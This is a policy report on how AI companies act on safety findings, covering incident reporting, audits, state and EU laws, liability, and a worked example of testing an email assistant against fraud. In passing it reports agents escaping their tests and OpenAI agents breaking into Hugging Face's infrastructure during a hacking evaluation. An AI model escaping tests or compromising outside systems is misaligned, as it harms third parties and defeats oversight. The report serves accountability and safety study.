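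A similar system could work for employees of AI companies. An engineer who thought OpenAI was wrong to continue its test in June could have reported a near miss without publicly accusing a colleague. A neutral body that collected such reports might have noticed that several developers' agents were escaping from their tests. But anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, which has many thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual incident could easily identify one of them.

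Confidentiality also works poorly once an incident has harmed outsiders. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had attacked it, and the boy's parents need to know what the chatbot told him. For this reason, aviation treats accidents differently from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, but federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. AI regulation could do the same, with confidential reports for near misses and public investigations after serious harm. Companies would still face lawsuits, but they would have less reason to fear the investigation itself.

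### Reopening the assessment and adding a test

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while taking the same hacking test. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That is encouraging for ChatGPT users, but the incident happened in a research environment without those protections. OpenAI needs to run the evaluation in that environment too, and to include other impossible tasks, since a model might learn to behave well only on this test.

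The homework company should start by reopening its impact assessment. The original listed excessive doses but not the danger of combining two products with the same drug. Assessors should add that harm and ask how many users it could affect. They should also reconsider any safeguard the company turned down, including the parents' request for an alert when their child asks about medicines.

Red-teamers then need a test that covers more than the boy's exact words. They could vary the illness, the products and the way a teenager mentions them, and withhold some of the questions from the engineers who make the repair. The grading rule has to change as well. If the team regrades its 30,000 stored conversations and finds 60 answers that left out a necessary warning, the failure rate was 1 in 500, or 20 times the limit. The team should send the auditor that result immediately, because the favourable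 conclusion relied on the old grading rule.

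## From finding to repair: whether companies act on what the tools show

The homework company now knows that its chatbot leaves out a necessary warning in about 1 of every 500 conversations about painkiller doses. If pupils' real conversations go wrong as often as the stored ones did, 200,000 conversations a month will produce about 400 bad answers, or more than 90 a week, until the company fixes the chatbot.

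Reliable follow-up needs a named owner, a deadline, a public response, a repair, a retest, and a consequence if the company does nothing. The company's record might read:

Version 2.1 omits the warning about other medicines containing the same drug in 60 of 30,000 stored conversations. The head of safety is responsible for the repair. The company must turn off answers about doses today and complete a permanent repair by 15 November. By 20 October, it must issue a public notice to parents that describes the failure without identifying the boy. To retest the repair, the auditor will grade 30,000 new conversations. If the repair is late or fails, answers about doses will stay off and the auditor will withdraw its conclusion.

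The last entry matters most because it shifts the burden of any delay from pupils to the company, whose product can't answer a common question until the repair passes.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for the outside verifiers that California plans to designate. For each serious problem, the verifier would specify what evidence would show that the company had dealt with it. The company would then correct the problem or give reasons for disputing the finding, and the verifier would retest and check whether the repair had caused new faults. A separate panel would review technical disputes, and unresolved problems would stay visible in the record. Verifiers couldn't sell repair advice to the companies they evaluate, so they wouldn't be judging repairs they had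 advised on. The proposal is weak on timing because it calls for correction deadlines for verifiers who make minor mistakes but offers companies only "a defined opportunity to respond".

### How often companies respond in public

The largest count of company responses so far is in Casper, Singh and colleagues' *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.

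They classed 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and point to a possible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Companies have little ground to object to this standard, since they wrote the frameworks it relies on. But many of those frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so the standard probably leaves out a lot of ordinary harm, such as bad advice about painkillers.

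Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no adequate public response to 154 of those (86.0%). To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

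Policymakers did little better. Casper and colleagues documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI's response is a good example. The company repaired both weaknesses within one business day and then published an account that credited the center, which seems to meet every part of the definition.

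The Center for American Progress' *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* reviews the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta six months after the think tank recommended safeguards for companies that build or deploy generative AI. It finds that none of the six had made the recommended changes. A company may reasonably reject a think tank's advice, which is a weaker reason to act than a demonstrated fault. But unless the company publishes a reply, outsiders can't tell whether it considered the advice and rejected it or never read it.

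Other cases are harder to classify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety after that year's misalignment incidents. The slowdown was public and presumably costly, but the companies were reacting to the incidents, so an evaluator who had reported a related weakness earlier couldn't necessarily count it as a response to their report.

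### Does silence mean inaction?

It would be a mistake to read the 86% as the share of risks that companies ignored. A company that repairs a model without telling anyone has still repaired it. The share of findings with an adequate public response depends on two quantities:

> public responses = share of findings repaired × share of repairs that the company publishes and attributes

Companies published and attributed repairs for about 14% of the findings. That count is equally consistent with several repair rates. Companies may have repaired only those findings, half of all the findings (publishing and attributing 28% of the repairs), or all of them (publishing and attributing one repair in seven).

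Companies have ordinary reasons not to say what prompted a repair, or not to make one. Their own staff may have found the weakness first, or it may have disappeared when they trained the next model. They may not want to tell attackers where to look. Some findings may be wrong, or concern models that a company has since withdrawn. Evaluators published the latest report in August 2026, less than four months before Casper and colleagues published their results, which left companies little time to retrain a model and write about it.

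A recent count of safety tests in China has the same problem. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading companies. It could match published safety results to only 31 and found no safety disclosure for 813. SemiAnalysis measured what companies published, as Casper and colleagues did in effect, so its count would miss any tests the companies ran privately.

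The 25 documented responses could also overstate the number of successful repairs, because a company may announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The 2025 forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says evaluation results are unlikely to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. The new count is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it.

A company's internal records would help to show whether it fixed a problem without announcing it or neglected it. The relevant records cover when a finding arrived, who dealt with it, what they decided and which version changed. An auditor could read a random sample of 50 such records in confidence and publish only the totals.

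Evaluators could also rerun the original tests on later versions. This needs less cooperation, but it shows only whether a weakness has gone, and newer models often improve for unrelated reasons. Evaluators would therefore need to compare reported weaknesses with similar unreported ones. Suppose 70 of 100 reported weaknesses disappear within six months, along with 60 of 100 unreported ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, reporting made a difference in only about 10 cases in 100. Evaluators could safely make this comparison with minor weaknesses by choosing at random which to report now and which to report six months later.

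A company that fixes a problem without disclosing the fix falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, however good the fix, because nobody outside the company can question what it did. The 86% is therefore weak evidence about repairs but fairly strong evidence about public accountability.

### Follow-up in aviation and drug manufacturing

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American aviation and drug manufacturing show how such procedures work. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates in aviation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both in drug manufacturing.

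| Step | Aviation | Drug manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | After an accident, the board sends a recommendation to a specific body, often the FAA | At the end of an inspection, FDA investigators give the plant's management a written list of problems |
| 2. Reply | The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to accept the recommendation, with a timetable, or refuse it, with reasons | The company has 15 working days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding what to do next |
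| 3. Publication | The board publishes the reply and says whether it finds it acceptable | If the violations are serious, the FDA usually publishes a warning letter, which asks for corrections and dates |
| 4. Repair | If the FAA agrees that an aircraft is unsafe, it orders owners to inspect or repair it by a set time | The company corrects its process, under the eye of a quality unit that can reject batches |
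| 5. Check | Mechanics record the work in the aircraft's maintenance records, which the FAA can inspect | The FDA generally inspects the plant again before closing the case |
| 6. Consequence | Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that hasn't complied | The FDA can withhold approval of new drugs made there, or ask a court to seize products or halt production |

The safety board most resembles an AI evaluator because it can't order repairs. Its advantage is that the department has to answer it publicly and on time. A law could give designated AI evaluators the same right without any power over the product, which would make Casper and colleagues' count much easier to interpret. The drug procedure is closer to what an AI regulator would need, since the same agency can find a problem, check the correction and punish a company that didn't make it.

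Aircraft certification is less independent than *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) suggests when it holds up aviation as an industry that doesn't take manufacturers at their word. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. Nine days after one crashed in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. This repair was quick but inadequate. A second aircraft crashed four months later, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

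AI also differs from aircraft in ways that affect follow-up. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that AI capabilities change quickly, and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness. A retest could therefore turn into an argument about the test. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once, while airlines have to repair aircraft one by one, so deadlines for AI could often be shorter. This doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded, because the developer can't make them install the new version.

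### Scoring companies on their promises

Researchers have also checked whether companies keep general promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing and security. A study published in 2025 scored them on eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did particularly badly on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Here too, companies that keep their security measures secret will score badly even if the measures are good.

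Later scoring has concentrated on companies' safety frameworks. Researchers who judged 12 of them against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, gave scores from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. They found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that five developers have fuller frameworks, but that these frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or clear authority over decisions. Without clear authority, no one is responsible for acting on a finding. The scorings used different criteria, so the drop from 83% to 34% doesn't mean that companies got worse.

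On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under that year's White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible.

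### Who can trigger a repair

At most developers, the company decides when a finding calls for action. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual procedure as one in which outside assessors can support the company's tests and check its methods. But an outsider's finding leads to new safeguards only if the company agrees that the model has crossed a threshold in its framework.

Deployers have a little more power. The homework company can switch off answers about doses immediately, but it can't retrain the underlying model. In the European Union, a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the European AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the AI Act. Elsewhere, the company mostly has to rely on its contract with the developer.

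Users have the least power to get problems fixed. Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They distinguish a duty that binds an institution from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, tells its agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. The study is mainly about governments' own systems, but it offers four questions for testing any rule: who is affected, what harm someone tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm.

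An audit or incident report about the homework chatbot would probably answer the first two. It would say that the failure affects teenagers and that the harm is poisoning. It needn't tell the boy's parents where to complain or who can order a repair, and the law gives them only partial answers:

- In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but the boy's poisoning wouldn't clearly qualify, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.
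- Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review. It covers important decisions about people, such as hiring, and Gaikwad and colleagues note that consumers can't sue under it themselves.
- In the European Union, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national authority, which then decides what to do.

In a talk on the proposal *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, the speaker said that users, journalists and researchers who find a flaw usually keep it to themselves, email one company or post it on social media. The boy's mother complained to the company, but she may have nowhere else to go if it dismisses her complaint.

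British financial services have a better arrangement. A bank generally has eight weeks to give a customer a final answer to a complaint. A customer who is dissatisfied or gets no answer can then go to an ombudsman for free. The bank has to comply with the ombudsman's decision if the customer accepts it. A similar body for AI could order a company to explain what its chatbot told the boy and pay compensation. It could also pass repeated complaints about the same fault to a regulator, which could order the company to fix the fault for everyone.

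### Insurance, procurement and liability

Where regulators can't or won't act, other businesses and the courts may put pressure on a developer. Insurers and large customers would be natural users of the grades and certificates that NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) discusses. Kalkar and colleagues expect both groups to commission evaluations, but don't offer evidence that this changes what companies do.

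**Insurance** encourages repair if insurers charge a company less, or agree to cover it at all, because it has fixed known faults. Insurers did something similar in computer security after losses from ransomware rose sharply around 2020, when many refused to cover businesses that didn't require a second check at login. But insurers can also avoid a risk they don't understand. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes this harm has no reason to care whether the company repairs its chatbot. The largest developers may also be rich enough to do without insurance, so insurers will probably influence deployers first.

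**Procurement** lets customers write follow-up into a contract. A school district could require the homework company to report serious failures within two days, repair them within 30 days and refund the district if the company fails to do so. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that governments buy frontier systems only from suppliers that answer set questions about control, and that large investors press the companies they own. Nobody has yet tested these proposals. Encouragingly, business customers have made security audits routine among cloud software companies by asking for them before buying. But Berrick found that companies may scrutinise well-known AI suppliers less, and many deployers are too small to negotiate with a leading developer.

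A buyer also needs the right to see the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about the agency's automated system. When state auditors asked for that data, the agency couldn't provide it in full or on time, which hampered later audits.

**Liability** provides the clearest recent example of a product change. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. About a month later OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents if the system detects signs of serious distress. The case drew heavy press coverage, and politicians and regulators were asking questions at the same time, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. OpenAI also fought the claim in court. Reviewers quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI company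 safety practices fall short of public commitments* advised the company to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims."

A lawsuit is a late way to get a product repaired, and a family that sues has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, using records that the company holds. New European product liability rules, which treat software as a product, make this easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A company that had kept a dated record of the finding, the repair and the retest could show it to the judge.

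## Joining the tools in one sequence: existing designs and a worked example

The maker of the homework chatbot voluntarily passed results from one tool to the next. Several laws and agreements now call for companies to do something similar. They differ in which tools they include, who receives the results and what a company risks by not complying.

| Design | Tools included | Handoffs required | Public consultation | Consequences |
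|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls and checks, outside audit | Internal and external findings go to a board committee, which has to make sure the company fixes the problems | None | None in law |
| California's SB 53 | Impact assessment, incident reports; outside evaluation if the company chooses | Assessment summaries and incident reports go to the state | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
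| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework and the report goes to the state | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice | Impact assessment, red-teaming, outside evaluation, incident reports | Test results feed the decision to accept a risk; incidents can reopen it | Optional | The code is voluntary, but breaching the AI Act can cost 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
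| EU Digital Services Act | Impact assessment, yearly audit | An auditor checks the assessment and safeguards; the company has to answer any recommendations | Encouraged | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

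1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

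This sequence is sensible because findings reach people who can overrule a product team. The second layer also responds to a real weakness. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

But the accord doesn't ask companies to write down who their models could harm or how much harm is acceptable. The auditor only has to say whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). A company whose controls were designed to do very little could therefore get a good report. The four layers don't include incident reporting either, although the White House task force on AI separately told companies in October to report incidents (Stan,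 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The signatories agreed on dates with the task force on 3 December. Each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). It will have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

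A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and the board could review compliance before the auditor has tested anything. Hiring early does let the auditor warn the company that a draft standard is too vague to check. But Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Its most useful effect may be to make all six companies' boards answerable for the same things, which would make it easier to notice if one fell behind.

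### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say whether, and to what extent, outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents and send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

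Most of these handoffs go from the company to the government, and few go from one tool to another. For example, a developer must report a serious incident to the state, but the developer decides in its own framework which events will trigger a revision of that framework.

This design makes more sense as a way to prepare for later laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence to help them choose. For that to work, the state needs to receive enough information about serious incidents and have a way to prioritize the reports.

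Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, using the same core template as California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027. The main addition is an annual audit, starting in 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says this duty has no equivalent in the other two states.

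Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, summarises the audit's terms. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. An audit summary and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days, and must also go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person harmed by a model can't use it to sue.

The audit makes a developer's published promises much easier to check, because someone outside the company has to compare its conduct with its framework. But the developer writes that framework and can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. The law limits this by listing subjects that every framework has to address. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, these include cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. But the listed subjects mainly concern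 catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass every audit without anyone checking whether its assistant helps fraudsters steal from pensioners.

### The EU code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and connects more of the tools than either state law does. A developer identifies risks, tests the model and decides whether each remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it set beforehand. It then explains its reasoning in a report to the European AI Office. Independent outsiders also have to evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

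The code clearly links incidents back to assessment. A developer must update its report if it has reason to think its case for accepting a risk no longer holds. One such reason is a serious incident or near miss, including one involving a similar model. Under this rule, another developer might have had to reconsider its own models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The developer still chooses its own limits, but it has to explain them to a regulator that can ask questions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Companies can refuse to sign the code and show in another way that they comply with the Act. Meta, which signed the White House accord, declined to sign the code in 2025.

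### What audits under the Digital Services Act show

The Digital Services Act is older than these AI rules and has already led to published audits. The EU adopted it in 2022, and its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess risks such as illegal content, harm to children and interference with elections. They must do so at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

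Every year the company pays an independent auditor to examine whether it has met its duties. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company has one month to explain in writing how it will follow each recommendation, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It later publishes the assessment, the audit and its reply. It can remove confidential details from the public versions, but it must send regulators the complete versions and its reasons for the cuts. A similar rule would have settled the argument between Anthropic and British MPs over METR's redacted report.

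The first audits appeared in late 2024. Many companies received a negative overall opinion, which sounds worse than it was, because under the rules a negative conclusion about one duty makes the whole opinion negative, even if the company met dozens of others. Readers have to check the separate conclusions to learn whether a company neglected children's safety or left some fields out of its advertising archive.

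On risk assessment, auditors mostly examined the process. They could confirm that a company had considered each risk listed in the law and had written down its safeguards, but they said much less about whether those safeguards reduced harm. The law requires safeguards to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but there were few agreed measures of this, so auditors often used definitions supplied by the companies. Some auditors also declined to draw conclusions about duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the audits were least informative about the duties where the Commission had the strongest doubts.

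They were also slow. The largest platforms made their first assessments in 2023, and the public couldn't read them until the audits came out more than a year later. That delay would be a serious problem for a chatbot whose model changes every few months.

The Act does require companies to answer their auditors, and this is the feature most worth copying. It can also cover generative AI that a large platform builds into its service. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, xAI's chatbot, to its platform.

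### No duty to ask the public

None of the five designs requires a company to consult the public and explain what it did with the answers. The White House accord and the two state laws leave consultation out. The EU code mentions surveys and community consultations as possible sources of information about risk, but a developer can use others instead. The Digital Services Act encourages companies to involve users, affected groups and civil society where appropriate, and to publish information about any consultations they hold.

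This omission affects every later step because the company has a lot of influence over which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable. Auditors then check the company's work against those choices.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a small company is building an assistant that can read and send email. All the numbers here are invented.

The company pays twelve people over 65 to spend an afternoon with a prototype. One lost money to an email that seemed to come from his bank. Another received a message from someone claiming to be a grandson who had lost his phone and needed help with rent. They worry that the assistant could fall for such messages while they are asleep.

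The company adds fraud to its impact assessment. It defines a failure as the assistant sending a fraudster money or private information without the user's approval, and sets a limit of 2% of test cases. It also bars anyone from approving the release until the whole 95% interval for the failure rate, meaning the range of rates reasonably compatible with the test result, is below that limit.

Red-teamers write 200 fraudulent emails, and the assistant fails on 14 of them (7%). Most of those 14 imitate banks, so the engineers stop the assistant from sending account details. The team then tries 200 variations on the original emails, and the assistant fails on three (1.5%).

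It would be easy to approve the release at this point, since 1.5% is less than 2%. But three failures are too few to give a precise rate. Wilson's formula, a standard method for calculating such intervals, puts the upper end at:

> (p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate of 0.015, n is the 200 trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.0150 + 0.0096 + 0.0194) / 1.0192 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3%. An assistant that failed exactly 2% of the time would do this well or better in about 43% of such tests, so the result doesn't confirm that the assistant meets the limit.

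With 200 trials, only a run with no failures would have been good enough, because the upper end would then be about 1.9%. If the assistant kept failing 1.5% of the time, the company would need just over 3,000 trials.

The company instead hires an auditor who used to investigate fraud. She reads the consultation record and the red team's cases and notices that nobody has tested the message from the grandson. She writes 150 new emails, including some from supposed relatives, and the assistant fails on nine (6%). Even the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so the company holds the release.

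The engineers then make the assistant ask for the user's approval before it emails anyone new. The auditor writes another 1,000 emails, and the assistant fails on eight of them.

| Test | Failures | Rate | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team, first version | 14 of 200 | 7.0% | 4.2–11.4% | Repair |
| Red team, after repair | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 0.5–4.3% | Not confirmed |
| Auditor, fresh cases | 9 of 150 | 6.0% | 3.2–11.0% | Hold release |
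| Auditor, after second repair | 8 of 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4–1.6% | Release |

The intervals account for chance but not for a bad choice of test cases, which is why the second test could look much better than the third. The red team had tried new versions of frauds the engineers already knew about, while the auditor tried different frauds. If she had received the red team's score without its cases or the consultation record, she might well have repeated its mistake.

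Two months after release, five users report that they sent money to fraudsters. Each had approved the message because they trusted the assistant's summary of the fraudulent email, "Your bank needs you to confirm a payment". The tests had counted a request for approval as a success.

The company switches off emails to new recipients and reopens the impact assessment. It adds misleading summaries to the list of harms and changes the definition of failure. Before the next round of testing, it asks some of the original twelve participants to use the approval screen, because an automated test can't show what a worried person will do with an urgent message from the bank.

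### Why more tools may not make a product much safer

The red team and the auditor both missed the misleading summaries because they used the same definition of failure. Simple arithmetic shows how much a shared blind spot can matter.

Suppose a company uses three tools, each of which catches 60% of a product's problems and misses the other 40%. If the tools miss problems independently, meaning that a miss by one says nothing about whether the others will miss it too, the chance that all three miss a problem is:

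> 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%

Now suppose that 20% of the problems are invisible to all three tools, perhaps because the company left them out of the description that everyone works from. Each tool catches 75% of the rest. It still catches 60% of all problems (0.8 × 0.75), so on its own it looks exactly as good as before. Together the tools now miss:

> 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.2125, or about 21%

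That is more than three times as many missed problems, and adding more tools of the same sort barely helps. A fourth would reduce the share of problems missed from 21.3% to 20.3%, and no number of them could bring it below 20%. If the company instead added a tool that catches 30% of the hidden problems and nothing else, that tool would find only 6% of all problems, but the share missed would fall to about 15%.

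Comparing what the tools found won't reveal the blind spot. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both, and software engineers have used the same method for bugs. If a product has 100 problems, two of these tools would find 60 each, with 45 in common, so together they would find 75. The method would estimate that the product has 60 × 60 / 45 = 80 problems. The company would think it had found 75 out of 80, because the 20 problems hidden from both tools don't affect the calculation.

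Real tools don't have a fixed catch rate, and one missed problem may be far worse than another. The calculation also leaves out repair. If a company fixes only half of what it finds, three fully independent tools still leave about 53% of the problems in the product, whereas a single tool leaves 46% if the company fixes 90% of what it finds. Outsiders can rarely tell how often a company fixes problems, but a developer that knows its own repair rate may do better to raise it before buying another test.

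### Pairs of tools that add the most

Two tools work best together when errors in one's evidence don't affect the other's. Red-teaming and incident reports are probably the best pair, because testers can look for a disaster before it happens, while incident reports come from situations nobody planned. For example, the five defrauded users found something that more than 1,500 test emails had not revealed.

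Consultation and red-teaming also work well together. People who have been cheated can describe how it happened without knowing anything about language models, and testers can then check whether the same methods would fool the assistant. Without consultation, testers may spend weeks on harms that worry other testers rather than the people affected.

Audits add the most when auditors collect their own evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects third-party assessments to bring more diverse perspectives than internal reviews, but this is less likely if every assessor starts from the same documents.

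The least useful pair is a company's impact assessment and an audit that only checks whether the company followed it. The auditor may catch dishonesty or carelessness, which is valuable, but will miss every harm the assessment left out. Illinois's audits and the White House accord's third layer both run this risk. Legislators could reduce it with little extra work by asking auditors to review complaints and incident reports before deciding what to examine, and to test some cases of their own. Two automated red-teaming systems built on the same model are another poor pair, since they may well miss the same attacks.

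### A minimum set for a small developer

Few small developers will meet the revenue and user thresholds in these laws, and most can't afford a formal audit. Brundage and colleagues put even a limited audit of a frontier company at $300,000 or more. A company with ten employees could still do the following:

1. Write a two-page impact assessment. It should cover the few worst harms that could plausibly happen, set a limit for each that a test could contradict, and name the person who can stop the release.
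2. Pay five to ten people who could suffer those harms to try the product and say what worries them.
3. Have someone who didn't build the product spend a few days trying to make it fail, and keep some test cases hidden from the engineers.
4. Give users and outsiders an address for complaints and flaw reports, have a named employee read them every working day, and save the records needed to investigate.
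5. Reopen the assessment after any serious report, and repeat the relevant tests after any repair or change of model.

If the company can manage only two tools at first, it should choose red-teaming and a complaints channel, because the evidence they produce differs most. It should still write at least half a page on what counts as a failure before testing starts.

Two small companies that don't compete could also test each other's products. They might go easy on each other, but each would bring test cases that the other's engineers hadn't seen. A formal audit becomes worthwhile when a large customer, an insurer or a regulator needs to rely on the result.

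With a budget of only 200 trials, a company can't confirm a failure rate as low as the homework chatbot's target of 1 in 10,000. If a harm is so serious that the company could accept it only at such a low rate, the company should restrict what the product can do. For example, an email assistant could write a reply to the supposed bank but be unable to send it or attach the user's account details.

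## Obstacles that arise when several tools run together

The email assistant example left out legal concerns. A real company would wonder who else might one day read its consultation notes and failure counts. It would probably have built on another developer's model, and it might want to compare results with a rival. These problems are manageable when a company uses one tool, but they grow when it tries to connect several.

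### Records that can end up in court

If the parents of the boy who was poisoned sued the maker of the homework chatbot in an American court, each side could demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The consultation record shows that parents asked for an alert and the company refused. The impact assessment lists painkillers as a danger, and the regraded tests show 60 missing warnings in 30,000 conversations. Each document might look harmless alone, but together they show what the company knew and when, and better handoffs between the tools make that account clearer.

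Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, warn that proper red-teaming leaves a considerable paper trail, which companies have a reason to avoid. A company can respond by keeping its reports vague. If testers report "opportunities to improve messaging about medicines" instead of 60 missing warnings, a plaintiff's lawyer has less to quote, but engineers can't reproduce the fault and auditors can't check the fix.

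A company can also have lawyers direct the work. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Eichen and colleagues, who are lawyers, thought it would probably cover red-teaming that a lawyer directs in order to advise on compliance. No court had ruled directly on the question when they wrote, and routine testing doesn't become privileged merely because a lawyer is present. They recommend two tracks, as the retailer Target used after thieves took its customers' data. One team investigated for the business and another for the lawyers, and the court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged.

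Their advice makes legal sense, but it obstructs almost every handoff:

| Advice for keeping privilege | Likely effect on the other tools |
|---|---|
| Use different teams for legal and business testing | Engineers may never hear what the lawyers' testers found |
| Share results only with staff who need them to deal with legal risks | The people revising the impact assessment may be left out |
| Tell outsiders nothing, or give them only a high-level summary | An auditor gets a conclusion without the cases behind it |
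| Tie each finding to a specific legal risk | Harms that no law covers may get less attention |

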